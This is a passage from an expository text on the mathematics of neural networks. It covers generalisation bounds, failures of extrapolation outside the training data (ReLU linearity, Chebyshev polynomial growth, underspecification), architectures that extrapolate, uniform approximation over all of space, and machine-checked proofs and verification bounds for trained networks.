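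Wilson reports that such bounds can be surprisingly tight. One guarantees an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. The bound also passes the random-label test, because a file that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten categories typically needs about 166,000 bits, or 21,000 bytes, which is too long for any guarantee.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling such functions simple does not explain why they predict well. Simplicity depends on the file format, and a function with a short description in one format can have a long one in another. The compression bound is a valid theorem, but the bound is small only when functions with short files happen to fit the data. Whether they fit depends on the photographs and their labels, and the theorem does not prove that they do. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a review of an idealised method that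 favours short computer programs, likewise concludes that the biases of deep networks are restrictive assumptions, as are the biases of any learning method that a computer can carry out.

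## Behaviour on inputs outside the training distribution

The sample bounds in the last section apply only to new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. A network can receive inputs unlike any it was trained on, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a price rises above every price on record. Universal approximation gives no guarantee for such inputs, and we can prove this from the theorem itself.

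### Two sets and one network

Let A be a region that the training inputs cover and B a region that contains none of them.

1. Suppose that A and B are compact and have no point in common.
2. Choose any continuous function f on A and any continuous function g on B. They need not have anything to do with each other.
3. The union of A and B is compact, because joining two closed and bounded sets gives a closed and bounded set.
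4. Let h equal f on A and g on B. Two disjoint compact sets always have a gap of some positive width between them, so any two points closer than that width lie in the same set. Therefore h has no jumps, and it is continuous on the union.
5. By the universal approximation theorem, for every tolerance ε some network stays within ε of h on the union. This network is within ε of f on A and within ε of g on B.

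Since g was arbitrary, good accuracy on A is compatible with any continuous behaviour on B. Take A to be the interval from −1 to 1, B the interval from 2 to 3, and let the target on A be 0. The network

c·ReLU(x − 1) − c·ReLU(x − 2)

is exactly 0 on A and exactly c on B. No test on A can distinguish c = 5 from c = −1,000,000.

The argument concerns all the networks that fit on A. Training may favour some of them, but any guarantee on B needs a further premise about the network, such as a limit on how steep it is, which ordinary training does not enforce. Suppose that neither the target nor the network changes by more than L per unit of distance, and that they differ by at most ε at the edge of A. At a distance r from the edge, they then differ by at most ε + 2Lr. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the error is at most 0.21 at a distance of 0.1. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*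 (2024) constructs ReLU networks that are no more irregular than their target on the unit cube, and derives a bound of this kind on how fast their error grows outside the cube.

### The tenth Chebyshev polynomial

Polynomials might seem safer than ReLU networks, because a polynomial that is exactly zero on an interval is zero everywhere. But a polynomial that is only nearly zero on an interval can be enormous outside it. The tenth Chebyshev polynomial is

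T₁₀(x) = 2T₅(x)² − 1, where T₅(x) = 16x⁵ − 20x³ + 5x

The degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial T₁₀ stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, so 0.001·T₁₀ approximates the zero function to within 0.001 there. Outside the interval, the error grows quickly. At x = 1.1, 0.001·T₁₀ is about 0.042. At x = 2, T₅ is 512 − 160 + 10 = 362, so T₁₀ is 2·362² − 1 = 262,087, and 0.001·T₁₀ is about 262.

Four quadratic layers can compute this polynomial. If we add it to the output of a quadratic network that fits its target perfectly, the error on the interval is still at most 0.001, but the prediction at x = 2 is off by 262.

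Among polynomials of degree at most n that stay between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1], none is larger in absolute value than the Chebyshev polynomial Tₙ at any point outside it. A network with four quadratic layers computes a polynomial of degree at most 16, so if its target is also a polynomial of degree at most 16, its error at x = 2 is at most 708,158,977 times its largest error on the interval. A fifth layer raises this factor to about 10¹⁸. Quadratic networks are universal only if their depth can grow without limit, and no finite factor holds for every depth.

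### A new distribution on the same inputs

The distribution of inputs can also change while every input stays in the compact set K. A clinic might see the same range of patients as before, but many more of the rare cases. A small uniform error on K keeps the average error small however often each input occurs.

A low average error protects much less. If the new distribution makes no set of inputs more than R times as likely as the old one did, the average error grows by at most a factor of R, because each error counts at most R times as much as before. The narrow spike from the first section had an average error of 0.0005 on the unit interval. If all new inputs fall between 0.5 and 0.501, they are 1,000 times as likely as before, and the average error is 0.5, which equals the bound. If the new distribution includes inputs that never occurred under the old one, no such R exists.

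Test scores measure average error, and guaranteeing a small error at every input can take an impractically large number of samples. So in practice, a shift in the input distribution can increase the error even if the inputs stay within K.

### What trained ReLU networks do

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on several target functions and examined their output outside the range of the training data. Along any straight line leading away from the origin, the output became almost linear as soon as it left that range. Straight lines fitted to these outputs accounted for more than 99% of the variation in every case.

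Every ReLU network eventually becomes linear, and Xu and colleagues show that this happens close to the data. They prove it for a network with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width, where the weights barely move during training. At a distance t from the origin, the slope is within a constant times 1/t of its final value. Roughly, this is because a unit ReLU(w·x + b) bends far from the origin only if its weights are almost perpendicular to the direction of travel. The share of units with random weights that bend beyond distance t falls like 1/t.

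Networks in these experiments therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks extrapolated linear targets well, provided that the training inputs covered all directions. If the target is x and all training inputs are positive, the networks ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) both fit perfectly, but at x = −5 the first returns 0 and the second returns the correct value, −5. Errors in the experiments were much larger when some input features were always positive or one was constant. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why accidental patterns in the data do harm. For example, if every photograph of a camel shows a desert, the data contain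 no examples in the direction "camel without desert".

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained one-hidden-layer networks with 64 units on x² between −3 and 3, using three different activation functions. All three versions fitted the training range almost exactly, but their outputs differed from one another outside it.

- **ReLU.** The network continues along its last straight piece. If that piece follows the tangent at x = 3, the network returns 6x − 9, which is 27 at x = 6, where the target is 36.
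- **Sigmoid.** The units level off, so the output does too, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
- **GELU.** This smooth relative of ReLU, common in language models, is t·Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the target is 40,000.

A GELU network trained to fit x² usually grows on both the left and the right, although each GELU unit is nearly flat on one side. Units with positive input weights grow on the right and units with negative ones grow on the left, and fitting x² normally takes both kinds. Of 15 trained networks, 14 had both kinds and grew on both sides. The other had only positive input weights, so its output levelled off on the left.

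### Falling back to a constant

The networks in these experiments have few input variables, and their outputs can be arbitrarily large. Rocha and colleagues report that Katie Kang and colleagues found a different pattern in networks with many input variables, whose predictions tended towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was the one that would have minimised the training loss, which for squared error is the average of the training labels. The pattern held on eight datasets with shifted inputs, for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three kinds of loss.

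Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to parts of modern networks that keep numbers within bounds, such as layers that rescale their inputs and output layers that produce probabilities. They consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling answer than an extremely large one. But a network that falls back to an average cannot be off by a factor of a million, and in some applications an average is a sensible default.

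### Equal scores, different behaviour

The three networks fitted to x² would get nearly the same score on test inputs between −3 and 3. At x = 200, however, the sigmoid network returns about 20 and the GELU network about 1,100, so we cannot use the score to predict a network's output there.

Networks of identical design can also behave differently outside the training distribution. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. They trained the same design several times, changing only details such as the random starting weights, and obtained models with nearly equal test scores. The models differed much more in stress tests on shifted data, such as blurred or distorted photographs. For a system that detects eye disease, the shifted data came from a type of camera absent from training. Someone who chose a model by its test score would in effect have picked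 its behaviour on the new camera at random.

One safeguard is to train several networks and distrust any input on which they disagree. This fails when they are all wrong in the same way. Rocha and colleagues tested this safeguard on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. Given the right family of formulas, the training data determined the answer at 56.3% of the distant test points. Groups of networks gave confident wrong answers at those points. Methods that measure uncertainty by distance from the data made the opposite error and rated the same points the most uncertain.

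### Polynomial networks

Xu and colleagues also trained networks with quadratic activations on a quadratic target. They found that two-layer networks extrapolated well but four-layer networks did not, and explained that additional layers produce higher-degree polynomials.

A network with one hidden layer of squaring units outputs a polynomial of degree at most 2, so its error against a quadratic target also has degree at most 2. By the Chebyshev bound, the error at twice the training range is at most T₂(2) = 7 times the largest error within the range. The four-layer networks have three hidden layers and an output layer, so they can reach degree 8, which raises the factor to T₈(2) = 18,817. Both networks can represent the target exactly, but a small error within the training range ensures a small error at twice that range only for the shallow one.

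In practice, the degree of the target is usually unknown in advance. Each quadratic layer doubles the degree of the network, which makes these layers efficient approximators but also makes their errors grow faster outside the training data. Experiments on one quadratic target don't show how large deep polynomial networks behave in general, since the bound gives only the worst case and training may keep the high-degree coefficients small.

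### Architectures that extrapolate

Extrapolation works when the network's fixed parts already contain the nonlinear steps of the problem. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with shortest routes. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the shortest known distance to each town u by

d(u) = the minimum over neighbours v of d(v) + w(v, u)

where w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. If two neighbours are at distances 3 and 5, with roads of length 4 and 1, the new distance is the smaller of 7 and 6. Multiplying every number by 1,000 changes nothing in the method.

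A graph neural network that takes the minimum over neighbours only has to learn the sum d(v) + w(v, u), which is linear, and ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions. The more common design adds up the neighbours' values, so its trained parts have to approximate the minimum. In the experiments, networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated much better to graphs with unseen sizes, structures and road lengths. The choice made less difference within the training distribution, because the trained parts can approximate a minimum well enough there.

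The training graphs still have to be varied. Xu and colleagues prove, again for networks of infinite width, that a network that takes a maximum at the end extrapolates correctly when finding the largest number of links at any node, if the training graphs are diverse enough. A training set made up only of rings, where every node has two links, does not meet this condition.

Changing the inputs can have the same effect. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues first gave the network only each body's mass, position and velocity. They then added the quantity

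m_v·(x_v − x_u) / |x_v − x_u|³

for each pair of bodies u and v. This is, up to a constant, the acceleration that body v causes in body u, so the network only has to add and scale. It extrapolated better to unseen masses and distances, but only because the researchers had put Newton's law into the inputs.

Symmetry helps in a similar but limited way. A network that receives only a point's distance from the origin gives the same output for all rotations of that point, however far away it is, but it still has to extrapolate when the distance is larger than any in the training data. Rocha and colleagues make this point about built-in symmetries in general. They also cite a study of 20,910 trained models by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, in which the class of architecture predicted which models would generalize beyond their training data. Some classes never generalized usefully, even with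 a great deal of data and training time.

### Approximation over the whole of space

All the theorems so far approximate the target on a compact set. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* asks which functions one-hidden-layer networks can approximate uniformly on all inputs at once, with no bound on their size. The main theorem has a condition on the activation function and one on the target:

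- The activation function is continuous and not a straight line, and it approaches a straight line on the far left and on the far right. The two lines can differ. ReLU, GELU, softplus and all continuous S-shaped functions qualify.
- The target is continuous and tends to zero far from the origin in every direction.

Networks with any fixed number of hidden layers can then approximate the target to any accuracy over the whole of space.

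This is surprising because, with two or more inputs, a network with one hidden layer cannot tend to zero in every direction unless it is zero everywhere. Each unit is constant along the directions perpendicular to its weights, so it forms an endless ridge. The proof avoids this problem by averaging many ridges.

With two inputs, three ReLU units can make a ridge whose cross-section is a tent of height 1 that falls to zero at a distance of 1 from its central line. The average of 1,000 such ridges, all passing through the origin at equally spaced angles, is 1 at the origin, where every ridge has height 1. A point at a distance of 10 lies on only about 64 of the ridges, so the average is at most about 0.064. Beyond a distance of about 640, a point lies on at most one ridge, and the average is at most 0.001. Using more ridges lowers this remainder further. The full proof starts from a peak of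 this kind, continues with Cybenko's argument by contradiction for two inputs, and uses a version of Stone's theorem for more than two.

Networks can also uniformly approximate some growing targets on the whole number line, if they can match the targets' growth. For example, √(1 + x²) differs from |x| by less than 1/(2|x|), so the difference tends to zero as |x| grows. Two ReLU units compute |x| exactly, and by the theorem further units can approximate the difference. ReLU networks can therefore approximate √(1 + x²) uniformly on the whole line.

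ReLU networks cannot approximate x², eˣ or sin x uniformly on the whole real line, because far from the origin they are straight lines. Quadratic networks are even more limited. They compute polynomials, and if two polynomials stay within a fixed distance of each other on the whole line, their difference is a bounded polynomial, which must be constant. So the only functions that polynomials can approximate uniformly on the whole line are polynomials.

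For bounded activation functions, the paper determines exactly which functions networks can approximate. With two or more hidden layers, these functions form an algebra, so networks can approximate the product of any two networks over the whole input space. If the activation function levels off at different values for large negative and large positive inputs, networks with two hidden layers can approximate every function that deeper networks can.

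Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its calculation is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that a ReLU network can extrapolate |x|, which it represents exactly, with almost no error, but fails on x². No ReLU network computes √(1 + x²) exactly, but some are close to it everywhere, so exact representation is not necessary for small errors far from the training data. Rocha and colleagues also mention an exception for targets that level off.

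A network's ability to represent a function outside the training region does not ensure that training will find the right continuation. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three teeth does not reveal the other forty-seven. The same problem arises when a network can only approximate the function. If a network trained on √(1 + x²) between −3 and 3 continues along the tangent beyond x = 3, its slope stays at about 0.95 while the function's slope approaches 1, and by x = 100 it is off by about 5. The version of the theorem for the whole space guarantees that a better network exists, but we cannot tell from data in a bounded region whether training has found it.

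### Machine-checked proofs of universal approximation

*Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (Bryant, Woodcock and Foster, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of universal approximation and presents this as a step towards trustworthy AI. The proof is about 1,350 lines long and written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker like Lean. It covers networks with one input on an interval from a to b, and any bounded activation function that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞.

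Their proof gives the network explicitly. It divides the interval into N equal parts and approximates the target f by a staircase of steep units, in which each unit adds the change in f over one part. One example is

f(x) = |x − 0.3| + 0.3 sin(6πx) + 0.2x(1 − x)

on the unit interval, with a tolerance of 0.01. The recipe gives N = 6,925 and input weights of about 61,000. This is far more than necessary. With straight pieces instead of steps, 37 ReLU units and a constant are enough, by the error formula for straight lines.

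Bryant and colleagues say that their work "enhances trust in neural networks" and that the theorem shows such a network can learn f. The proof does establish the theorem, at least for networks with one input. It also answers the complaint that universal approximation theorems never give a sufficient number of units, provided we know a bound on how fast f changes. But the proof includes no training procedure. It calculates the output weights directly from the values of f at 6,926 points.

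The proof also does not cover inputs outside the interval, as the network in the example shows. Just outside the interval, at x = −0.01, the formula gives about 0.25, but every unit is off, so the network returns almost exactly 0. At x = 2, every unit is fully on and the network returns 0.7, but the formula gives 1.3.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, prove a more general version in Lean, for ReLU networks with any number of inputs on any compact set. They also deal with the gap between real numbers and computer arithmetic. For a network that runs in single precision, they bound the total error by the sum of three parts:

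- the error of the ideal network against the target
- the error from rounding the weights to single precision
- the error from rounding during the calculation

The calculation must also not overflow. Floating-point error can be the largest part of the total error, as it was for the softplus network for x² with h = 0.01, and a theorem about exact arithmetic does not cover it.

### Bounds for one trained network

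These theorems prove that good networks exist, but to trust a particular trained network, we need facts about its own weights. Besides the approximation theorem, George and colleagues provide tools for computing such facts and checking them in Lean. Given a region of inputs, their method calculates bounds on the network's output that hold throughout the region.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of each unit through the network. Consider ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|. For x between 2 and 3, the first unit lies between 2 and 3 and the second is 0, so the method gives the exact output range, 2 to 3. For x between −1 and 1, each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives an output range of 0 to 2. This bound is valid but loose, since the true maximum is 1. The method treats the two units separately, although they are never both positive.

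A better method, CROWN, bounds each unit by a straight line in the input instead of a constant. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the output is at most 1. Splitting the interval at zero and treating each half separately would also give the exact answer, but the number of regions can grow quickly in larger networks.

For a classifier, the goal is often to prove that small changes to an input leave the answer the same. This holds if the lowest possible score of the chosen category is above the highest possible score of every other. George and colleagues checked this for a linear classifier of small digit images, with no hidden layers, allowing each input value to change by up to 0.02. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean confirmed that the answer could not change for 318.

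Networks with hidden layers were harder to verify. George and colleagues tested 30 properties of networks trained on MNIST digits, using the format of an annual competition for verification tools. Inside Lean, interval bounds proved none of them and CROWN proved 6. A stronger method outside Lean reported 13, but George and colleagues do not count such results as verified until Lean has checked them. The methods returned "unknown" for the remaining properties, which does not mean those properties are false. The checks also ran in double-precision arithmetic, whose results Lean's logical core cannot verify, so they rest on an assumption about that arithmetic.

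Unlike a universal approximation theorem, such a bound applies to the network people will actually use, and the region can lie outside the training data. For the network c·ReLU(x − 1) − c·ReLU(x − 2), splitting the interval from 2 to 3 finely enough and bounding the output on each piece shows that the output is close to c. Whether c is correct depends on the target, so we need a specification to check it.

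Physics-informed networks learn to satisfy a known equation, such as one for the flow of a fluid. George and colleagues bound the network and its derivatives over a region and combine these bounds into a limit on how far the network is from satisfying the equation there. For photographs there is no such equation. A checker can prove that small changes to the pixels don't change the answer "cat", but it cannot prove that the answer is right, because there is no formula for what a cat looks like.
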